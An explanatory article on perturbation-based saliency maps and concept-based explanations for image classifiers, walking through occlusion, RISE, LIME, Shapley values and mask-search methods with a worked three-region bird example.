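# Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps and Concept-Based Explanations of Image Models

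## What is a saliency map, and what question is it meant to answer?

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks which parts mattered to a machine-learning model's output. (In the study of human vision, the term means a map of where people's eyes land first.) To make a perturbation-based saliency map, a program changes parts of the image, runs the model on each altered copy and records how much the output changes. Concept-based explanations use words familiar to people, such as "stripes" or "beak", to try to describe what the model responded to. The best known, TCAV, measures how sensitive the model's output for a class is to such a concept. Both methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to help people understand the behaviour of large learned models.

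People want such explanations mostly because they worry that a model is right for the wrong reason. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them. Image models also rely on incidental cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list well-known cases: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a medical model that detected pneumonia from markers that differed between hospitals. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes a model that treated chest X-rays of COVID patients as similar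 because the images carried similar text annotations.

Test accuracy does not show that a model relies on a copyright tag. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the tag too, and accuracy stays high until the model is used on images without it. A heatmap that is brightest on the tag would reveal the problem on the first image.

### The classifier and its outputs

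An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. The input is a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels comes to 150,528 of them. The output is one number for each class the model knows. Write $f_c(x)$ for the raw score of class $c$ on image $x$. The usual name for this raw score is the logit; it can take any value, positive or negative, and the class with the largest logit wins. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

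$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}.$$

It matters whether an explanation refers to a class's logit or its probability. Suppose a model recognizes only two birds, and its logits for a photograph are 5 for flicker and 4 for sparrow. The probability of flicker is then about 0.73. If covering a patch of the picture lowers the sparrow logit to 2 and leaves the flicker logit at 5, the probability of flicker rises to about 0.95. The patch was therefore evidence against flicker if we measure probabilities, but irrelevant to flicker if we measure logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Others prefer probabilities because they are bounded and closer to what the model's user sees. Neither choice is wrong, but they can produce different maps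 of the same image.

An image model turns pixels into logits through a series of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, an activation roughly keeps the image's spatial layout. It consists of small grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Early channels tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex patterns such as fur or eyes. Concept-based methods work on these activations, whereas saliency maps explain the model's output in terms of the pixels.

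### Attribution, and three ways to compute it

An attribution is a number given to each input feature for its part in one model output. The features may be single pixels, square patches or larger regions. A saliency map is nothing more than the attributions drawn as a heatmap. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts the question behind the exercise as which parts of the input were "most responsible" for the prediction, and a good deal hides in the word "responsible". Attributions can carry a sign, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it, though many heatmaps drop the sign and show only the size. Many methods also require the attributions to add up to something. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the requirement as

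$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $x'$ is a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of the evidence. Under this rule an attribution is a share of a definite quantity. Without it, an attribution may only rank the pixels.

The methods fall into three families, and the practical difference between them is how much of the model they need to get at.

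Gradient methods need the model's derivatives. The gradient of a logit is the list of rates at which it changes as each input number changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use with a linear model, $f_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, in which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient at that image. Their saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel (the largest of the three, for a colour image), so the brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the score the most. The method takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. However, the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss pixels that matter. If the score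 climbs as a patch gets redder and then levels off, a patch that is already fully red has a gradient near zero, even though the score would collapse without it.

Methods with modified backward propagation need the layers themselves, with their weights and activations. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer under the name of relevance. In its simplest rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

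$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Suppose a unit has relevance 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value. The relevance is divided in proportion, so the inputs receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance that reaches the pixels forms the map. The division rule determines how much relevance each pixel receives, as the derivative does in a gradient method, and a different rule gives a different map.

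Perturbation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output. Later methods differ in what they cover and how they turn the outputs into attributions. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022), which compares such methods on game-playing programs, says their main advantage is that the same procedure applies to any model, whatever its internal design. They can even be used on a model available only as a service, as long as the service returns scores. However, the model has to run many times to produce a single map.

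The families overlap somewhat. Grad-CAM, a very common method, averages the gradient over each channel of a late layer, sums the channels' activations using those averages as weights, and keeps the positive part. Surveys usually classify it as a gradient method, but it also needs the activations.

### Where, what, and what if

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much a good-looking map leaves open. A classifier labels a photograph as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, and the map is brightest on the bird's head, around the black eye and a red stripe. A person who sees this will tend to conclude that the evidence lay in the head, that it was the red stripe a birdwatcher would mention, and that the label would have been different if the stripe had been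 a different colour.

The map directly supports only the claim about location, and only as far as one trusts the method. The head contains a colour, an outline, a beak, an eye and the distances between them, all within the same few hundred pixels. A heatmap has one number per pixel, so it cannot separate properties that occupy the same place. Achtibat and colleagues call location the "where" question and these properties the "what" question. They add that maps for the other birds also nearly always pointed to the head or upper body, so location does little to distinguish the model's reasons for one species from its reasons for another. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, still lists it as a limitation that a map does not distinguish a "bird beak" from a mere "bright area", and Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start from the same gap between important pixels and meaningful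 concepts.

In the Clever Hans cases, a copyright tag is easy to catch on a saliency map because it sits in a corner, away from the horse, so its location is enough to identify it. A colour cast over the whole photograph, or a staining pattern in the tissue a pathologist would examine, shares its pixels with the legitimate evidence. The map for a model that relies on the stain could therefore look just like the map for a model that relies on the cells.

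Perturbing an image shows how the model responds to that particular change, but not how it would respond to others. If the flicker's score drops after a black square covers the head, the model could be using the red, the beak or the outline. To learn about the colour, one would have to repaint the stripe and leave the rest alone. Some methods do aim at this kind of change. Counterfactual explainers, which Delzer and Bender discuss alongside heatmaps, construct a minimally altered image that flips the model's decision, so that a person can compare the two pictures. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change under an outside intervention on a feature, from the association that most attribution methods compute relative to some chosen reference. That association becomes causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

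A saliency map is also meant to explain a particular output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so neither shows why the model prefers the husky. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this problem to a lack of agreement about what saliency maps are for. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" and "Why dog?" are different questions, and they require explaining different outputs. To compare the two breeds, the natural choice is the difference between their logits, $f_{\text{husky}}(x) - f_{\text{shih tzu}}(x)$. A wet nose that adds equally to both logits cancels out in this difference, although it may be highlighted in the map for either class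 alone. A map's label therefore needs to include the output it explains.

### One image or a whole class

The explanations described so far are local, meaning they account for the model's output on one image. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class, or what it has learned in general. Simonyan and colleagues presented both kinds in the same paper. Besides the saliency map, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the score of a class as far as possible, with a penalty on extreme values. The resulting picture shows something of what the network has learned about a class such as "goose" or "ostrich", independent of any particular photograph.

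People who look for wrong cues usually want the global answer, which covers the model's behaviour across many images. A map that highlights the copyright tag in one horse picture proves little about the other ten thousand, and *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that nobody can look through that many maps by hand and hope to catch rare behaviour. A program can cluster the maps so that a person inspects a few groups instead. But maps record positions, so the groups tend to form around positions too, and two horse pictures with the same tag in opposite corners may land in different groups.

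Concept-based methods start with what a network has learned in general. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of these methods, describes heatmaps as inherently local and the link between a concept and a network's internal features as inherently global, since the link is the same for every image. The global link can identify a property that a heatmap leaves unnamed, but it doesn't show whether that property decided a particular case. For example, a network may have learned to represent red spots, and red spots may matter to the flicker class overall, without a red spot having decided how the network classified this bird.

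### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation of a model can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They write about language models, but both terms have become standard for image models too. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

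A saliency map can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to people, or the reverse. If a model labels an image "horse" because of a copyright tag, a map that highlights the tag is faithful and does what people wanted it to do, even though the tag is an implausible reason to call something a horse. A map that traced the horse's outline instead would please more people but hide the model's fault.

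Showing that an explanation is useful also doesn't show that it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

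In medical imaging, a third property, localisation, often stands in for faithfulness. Localisation is the overlap between the bright area of the map and a region that an expert has outlined, such as a tumour. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue that localisation and faithfulness should be kept apart, because a classifier may use evidence both inside and outside the tumour, and a map confined to the tumour would then be incomplete. Localisation compares the map with what a doctor expects to matter, so it is closer to plausibility. Their working definition of faithfulness is whether the regions that the map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, and the result depends on which intervention the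 tester picks, but it is measurable.

Asking people whether a map looks faithful is not a reliable test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose some information on some inputs. They suggest that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for which models and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

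## How do perturbation methods compute a saliency map?

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 explanation methods that remove features. They found that the methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they summarise the outputs as an attribution. Two methods can obtain identical scores from the same model on the same altered images and still draw different maps, because they summarise the scores differently.

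Most of the methods remove pixels with a mask, which has one number for each pixel: 1 to keep the pixel, 0 to replace it with the same pixel of the baseline $x'$, and anything in between to mix the two. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, write the general form as

$$x_m = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot x',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The choice of baseline can change a map a good deal, but the arithmetic that turns scores into attributions is the same for any baseline.

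### Three regions and eight masks

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. A photograph of a bird has three regions, the head (H), the body (B) and the background (G), and a classifier gives these scores for the bird's species:

| Visible parts of the bird | Neither | Head only | Body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Three regions make eight possible masks. The background never affects the score, so each of the four scores occurs twice, once with the background and once without it.

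Adding only the head to an empty picture raises the score by 0.6, and adding only the body raises it by 0.4. Adding both raises it by 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the sum, because the two parts supply some of the same evidence. Attribution methods handle this overlap differently, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Their map showed that probability directly, so the important places appeared as dips. Later implementations plot the drop instead. If $K_\lambda$ is the set of square positions that cover pixel $\lambda$, and $x_k$ is the image with the square at position $k$, then

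$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|K_\lambda|}\sum_{k \in K_\lambda} \big[f(x) - f(x_k)\big].$$

The drops are averaged because neighbouring positions of the square overlap. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) also divides each drop by the number of pixels in the square, which rescales the map without changing its pattern.

The settings are the size of the square and the stride, which is how far the square moves each time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a square of 64 by 64 pixels and a stride of 8 on images of 224 by 224. That gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 altered images, so the model runs 442 times including once on the original. A pixel away from the edges lies under 64 different squares, so its attribution is an average of 64 drops. Some of those drops may come from evidence up to 63 pixels away, which is why occlusion maps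 look blurred. A smaller square gives a sharper map, but it may hide too little to affect the model's output, for example if it covers one eye of a dog and leaves the other visible.

In the bird example, hiding the head lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, hiding the body lowers it to 0.7, and hiding the background doesn't change it. Occlusion therefore assigns 0.4 to the head, 0.2 to the body and 0 to the background. These add up to 0.6, although the whole image scores 0.8 more than the empty one. The missing 0.2 is the part of the score that either the head or the body can supply without the other. Hiding only one of them doesn't remove it, so occlusion credits it to neither.

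With more overlap, the result can be badly misleading. If the head alone or the body alone were instead enough for the full 0.9, hiding either one would have no effect. Occlusion would then give both zero, even though hiding both would drop the score to 0.1. A program can detect this only by hiding several regions at once.

### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides random combinations of regions. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the expected score over random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

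$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big].$$

To estimate this from a sample of $N$ masks, one would collect the masks in which the pixel is visible and average their scores. Multiplying each score by $M_i(\lambda)$ does the collecting, because it leaves the score alone when the pixel is visible and turns it into zero when it is not. If each pixel is visible with probability $p$, then about $pN$ masks show it, and the average becomes

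$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

The formula also gives the entire map as a sum of the masks, each weighted by the score the model gave to the image with that mask applied.

The program builds each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, setting each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, which gives the cells soft edges, and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. Petsiuk and colleagues chose these coarse masks over switching each pixel on or off independently for two reasons. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ possible masks, against $2^{49}$ for the small grid, and a larger space takes more samples to explore. Scattered changes to single pixels can also change a network's score sharply for reasons unrelated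 to the picture's content. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image networks.

For the bird at $p = 0.5$, all eight masks are equally likely, so we can use each mask once instead of sampling at random. The head is visible in four masks, with scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. These add up to 3.2, and dividing by $pN = 4$ gives 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the body. The background is visible in four masks, with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.55.

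The background never affects the score, but it still receives an attribution of 0.55, the mean score over all eight masks. Every irrelevant pixel in a RISE map receives the overall mean, because its visibility gives no information about the score, and so the mean over the masks that show it is the same as the mean over all masks. A region that lowers the class score gets a value below the overall mean, but usually still a positive one, so a raw RISE value means little unless it is compared with that mean.

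The offset often disappears when the map is drawn as a heatmap. Brunke and colleagues, for instance, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which would turn the bird's 0.8, 0.7 and 0.55 into 1, 0.6 and 0. The picture then looks right, but rescaling sets the lowest value to 0 even in an image where every region matters.

The value of $p$ changes the contrast of the map even when the model stays the same. The head exceeds the background by 0.52 at $p = 0.1$, by 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and by only 0.04 at $p = 0.9$. When nine tenths of the image is visible, the body is almost always visible to compensate for a missing head, and the background almost always appears alongside both.

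Random masks also add random error, which Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge as a cause of noisy maps. Some of it comes from dividing by $pN$, the expected number of masks that show a pixel, instead of the actual number. If a model gave 0.9 to every masked image, its map should be flat, but with 8,000 masks of zeros and ones the values would scatter around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. That is small compared with the gap of 0.25 in the bird example, but in a real photograph one cell in 49 may contribute so little that the scatter can hide it.

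Brunke and colleagues tested how often RISE maps converge for ResNet-50. They computed each image's map three times with independent masks, up to 32,768 per run, and counted it as converged if the three versions were close enough to one another. With the standard grid and $p = 0.5$, only 389 of 1,000 random photographs passed. They set the cut-off at the peak of a histogram of distances and checked it by eye. A looser cut-off would have passed more images, but they were already using four times the usual number of masks. For a photograph of a goldfish, the runs agreed when $p$ was lowered to 0.1, though only near the end of the 32,768 masks. They did not agree at $p = 0.5$, 0.7 or 0.9. Anyone who uses RISE can repeat this check by computing a map twice with fresh masks and comparing the results.

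### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated model may behave simply near one input, so LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one near that input and takes the explanation from the simple model.

For an image, the program first cuts the picture into superpixels, groups of adjoining pixels of similar colour. It then makes copies of the image in which a random selection of superpixels is grey, and runs the classifier on each. A copy corresponds to a list $z$ of ones and zeros, one for each superpixel, with 1 for visible and 0 for grey. The simple model is linear in this list:

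$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

The program chooses the weights to make $g$ match the classifier, and it cares more about copies that resemble the original:

$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the altered copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's importance decreases with distance. The fitted weight $w_j$ is the attribution of superpixel $j$. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of superpixels (ten in their image examples) with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fit weights for only those. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the published code with 1,000 copies per image.

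If LIME treats all eight masks of the bird photograph as equally important, the best weight for a region is the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it hidden. For the head that is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, for the body 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and for the background 0.55 − 0.55 = 0. The first number in each subtraction is the RISE value. LIME uses the same images and scores as RISE, but it subtracts the mean score with the region hidden, so an irrelevant region gets a weight of zero.

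The linear model does not fit the classifier exactly. Its constant $w_0$ is 0.15, so it predicts 0.95 for the whole image and 0.15 for the empty one, where the classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1. It also underestimates the head alone and the body alone by 0.05 each. A linear model cannot express that the head adds less to the output once the body is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a program can measure such errors on its own samples and show them to the user with the explanation.

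The distance weights change the attributions. If the squared distance is the number of hidden regions and $\sigma = 1$, copies with most of the bird visible dominate the fit, and the attributions fall to about 0.45 for the head and 0.25 for the body. As $\sigma$ shrinks, they approach 0.4 and 0.2, the values from occlusion. In this example, then, LIME approaches occlusion as the neighbourhood shrinks and the equal-weights version as it grows. According to Sarpong and Commey, the issue behind LIME, occlusion and RISE is which neighbourhood counts as local. Nothing in the image or the model determines this, so the user has to choose a neighbourhood and should report it.

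Another problem is that the method can only credit whole superpixels, which a segmentation algorithm draws by colour without using the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues object that these superpixels may not match the regions the model relies on. For example, a dark beak may fall in the same superpixel as the dark branch behind it, and the attributions then cannot separate the two. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No pattern of present and absent superpixels can express that evidence, because it lies in the tone of the whole picture.

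### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

In the bird example, the head adds 0.4 to the model's score when everything else is already visible, which is what occlusion measures, but 0.6 when it is added to an empty picture. Shapley values average a region's contribution over every order in which the regions could appear. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games in which several players earn a payoff together.

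Three regions can appear in six orders. The head raises the score by 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before the body and by 0.4 in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The body adds 0.4 when it comes before the head and 0.2 when it comes after, which averages to 0.3. The background adds nothing in any order. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores of the full and the empty image. Shapley values split the overlap of 0.2 equally between the head and the body.

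Writing out every order is wasteful, because all that matters is which regions are visible before region $i$ arrives. If $F$ is the set of all $M$ regions and $v(S)$ is the score with only the regions in $S$ visible, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

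In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for using Shapley values. They considered explanations of the same linear form as LIME's and required three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the constant add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are visible, its attribution does not fall. Using earlier results in game theory, they showed that Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties. LIME with its usual weights lacks at least one of them. In the bird example it lacks local accuracy, since the fit gives 0.95 for an image that scores 0.9.

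This is a strong argument for anyone who wants to divide an output into shares, but it assumes that $v(S)$ is already defined. Someone still has to decide what score the model would give with some regions missing, and Sarpong and Commey call that often the most consequential modelling choice in the calculation. Two programs can both compute Shapley values correctly and still give different results because they fill in the missing regions differently.

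Equal-weights LIME and Shapley values agree on the bird because only two regions interact. They differ when three regions interact. If a model gives a score of 1 when three regions are all visible and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value of each region is 1/3. The regression with equal weights gives each region 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the score unassigned. Occlusion gives each region 1, since hiding any one of them drops the score to 0.

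The exact calculation runs the model once for every subset of regions, so the number of runs doubles with each added region. Ten superpixels require 1,024 runs, twenty require about a million, and fifty require about $10^{15}$. An exact calculation over single pixels is infeasible, so programs group pixels into superpixels or patches and run the model on only a sample of the subsets.

The obvious way to sample is to draw random orders and average the gains. Lundberg and Lee found another way, KernelSHAP, which computes the values by weighted regression, as LIME does, but with different weights. For a mask that leaves $|z|$ of $M$ regions visible, the weight is

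$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

The denominator is zero for the empty image and the full image, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match the model exactly on both. In the bird example, this fixes the constant at 0.1 and the sum of the attributions at 0.8. The other six masks each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit under these two constraints gives attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which are again the Shapley values.

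KernelSHAP's weights become uneven with more regions. For ten superpixels, a mask that shows or hides a single one has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that shows five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the picture is hidden, so a nearly empty image hardly counts, whereas KernelSHAP gives it as much weight as a nearly complete one. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) places both methods in a longer line of work that fits additive models to games, in which different weights lead to different recognisable attributions.

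The regression can also reduce the number of model runs needed. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), it estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over random orders did. The test models were two decision trees, one that used ten features and one that used three out of a hundred, so it is unclear how many runs the regression would save for a deep network with strong interactions between superpixels. When KernelSHAP uses a sample of masks, its estimate varies with the sample, as RISE's does. With all $2^M$ masks the estimate is exact, and the time needed to solve the regression, which grows with $M^3$, is trivial compared with the time needed to run the model on every mask.

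| Method | Head | Body | Background | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Drop in score when only this region disappears |
| RISE, $p = 0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 | Mean score while the region is visible |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Mean score with the region minus mean score without it |
| LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | The same difference, mostly from nearly complete images |
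| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Average gain over all orders of appearance |

All five rows rank the head above the body and the body above the background, so any of them will do here for finding where the evidence is. The differences matter when someone reads the numbers as amounts. For example, the head counts twice as much as the body only in the occlusion row.

Waiting time depends on the size of the model and the hardware as well as the number of runs. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes, while explaining one from a collection of 1,000 small decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 samples. Because the altered images don't depend on one another, a graphics processor can handle them in batches.

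### Searching for a mask

The methods described so far use masks that are chosen in advance or drawn at random. Other methods search for a single mask with a particular effect. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two targets for this search. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

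The two regions can look very different for the same image. In the paper's example of a seal, the sufficient region contained little more than parts of the face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the animal from it, yet the classifier was over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger, because much of the seal is still visible after the whiskers are removed.

The bird example shows the same pattern, but the result depends on the minimum score that counts as confident. If the minimum is 0.6, the head is the answer to both questions, because it scores 0.7 on its own and removing it destroys the classification by lowering the score to 0.5. If the minimum is 0.45, either part of the bird is sufficient on its own, so the search would return whichever part covers fewer pixels. To destroy the classification, it would have to remove both parts.

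Trying every possible region is hopeless in a real image. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), by Fong and Vedaldi, turned the search into an optimisation problem. The program treats the mask as a set of adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 and changes them step by step, following the gradient, to lower the class score while hiding as little as possible. With 1 for a visible pixel, the quantity to minimise has the form

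$$f_c(x_m) + \lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m_u) + \lambda_2 \sum_{u \sim v} |m_u - m_v|^{\beta}.$$

The first term is the score of the masked image. The second measures the hidden area, and the third penalises differences between the mask values of neighbouring pixels $u$ and $v$, which favours smooth masks. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. After the search, the hidden area is the saliency map.

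Without the smoothness penalty, the search tends to find scattered single pixels that lower the score but have no visible relation to the object. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, and replacing any one of them moves the logit up or down at random by 0.01. Replacing 2,500 pixels at random would typically move the logit by only about 0.5, because most of the small effects cancel. But a search that can choose each pixel separately will pick 2,500 that all lower the logit, reducing it by 25. This is an adversarial perturbation, a change selected to exploit the network's sensitivity to details that people ignore. A smooth mask can't select pixels this way, because hiding one pixel means hiding its neighbours too, and their effects cancel as they do in a random choice. If a smooth mask still lowers the score, it more likely does so by covering something the network recognises. The coarse grid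 in RISE gives some of the same protection.

The smoothness penalty is high for a mask that closely follows a thin object, such as a whisker or a line of text, so the mask spreads into the surrounding area. The width of the bright area in an optimised map therefore depends partly on $\lambda_2$.

The penalty on area can also prevent the search from singling out one important region. Suppose the three regions of the bird photograph have equal areas and the search can hide only whole regions. It looks for the mask that minimises the score plus $\lambda_1$ times the hidden fraction of the image. Hiding the head lowers the score by 0.4, and hiding the body as well lowers it by another 0.4. Each hidden region adds $\lambda_1/3$ to the penalty, so the search hides the whole bird when $\lambda_1$ is below 1.2 and nothing when it is above 1.2. No setting singles out the head.

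Extremal perturbations, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced in 2019, avoid this by fixing the area beforehand. The program looks for the smooth mask of a given size, say a tenth of the image, that keeps the score as high as possible, and can repeat the search for other sizes. On the bird image, a mask limited to one region selects the head, with a score of 0.7, and a mask limited to two adds the body, with a score of 0.9. This shows how much of the picture the model needs for a given score. Nobody has to tune a trade-off between score and area, but someone still has to choose the sizes and the degree of smoothness.

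A mask search usually needs the model's gradients, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, so it usually can't work from inputs and outputs alone. But a search of 300 steps takes only 300 forward and 300 backward passes, while RISE takes thousands of runs. *Series Saliency* (2020), which applies the idea to time series, contrasts this search for each input with the approach of Dabkowski and Gal, who train a second network to produce the masks. Once trained, the second network produces a map in a single pass, which is fast enough for video. However, the map also depends on what that network has learned, so a mistake in the map could come from either network.

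### Which output to measure

All of these methods can use any number the model produces as the score, and the choice of score can affect the map as much as the choice of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep. They also applied RISE to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and got different maps for "horse" and "carriage" from the same street scene.

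Zeiler and Fergus also monitored the activation of a channel inside the network. In a picture of a car, the most active channel in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A saliency map for that channel would have highlighted the text, which had little effect on the classification.

An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes, so it has no single score to monitor. *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, 2021) adapts RISE by choosing one detection to explain and comparing it with the detections in each masked image. The method weights each mask by this similarity instead of by the class score. The similarity accounts for the box's position as well as its category, so the map can show what the detector relied on to place the box.

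Game-playing agents make the choice of output harder still. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Each agent's network produces one number for every possible action and another that estimates how well the game is going. The researchers blurred a small spot of the current frame, with the blur fading out smoothly from the centre, and left earlier frames as they were. The idea is to make the agent uncertain about what is there, such as the exact position of a ball, without inserting a foreign object like a grey square. If $\pi(I)$ is the list of raw action scores, before the softmax, for frame $I$, and $I'$ is the frame with the blur at position $\lambda$, the attribution of that position is

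$$S(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2,$$

half the sum of the squared changes over all actions. To save time they placed the blur at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame, which makes 256 positions, and enlarged the result to full size. Even so, a video of 2,000 frames takes more than half a million runs of the network.

A value map was computed separately from the action map, using the agent's estimate of how the game was going, and the two maps could differ in the same frame. In Space Invaders, the action map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim at it. The alien was bright in the value map by the time the agent fired, shortly before the reward for hitting it.

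The squared formula includes every action, not just the one the agent was about to take. Suppose an agent can move left, move right or fire, and gives these actions scores of 2, 1 and 1, so it moves left. Blurring one spot lowers all three scores by 1. The formula gives that spot a saliency of 1.5, although the agent prefers "left" as strongly as before. Blurring another spot lowers only the score for "left" by 1, which removes the preference, but the formula gives that spot a saliency of only 0.5.

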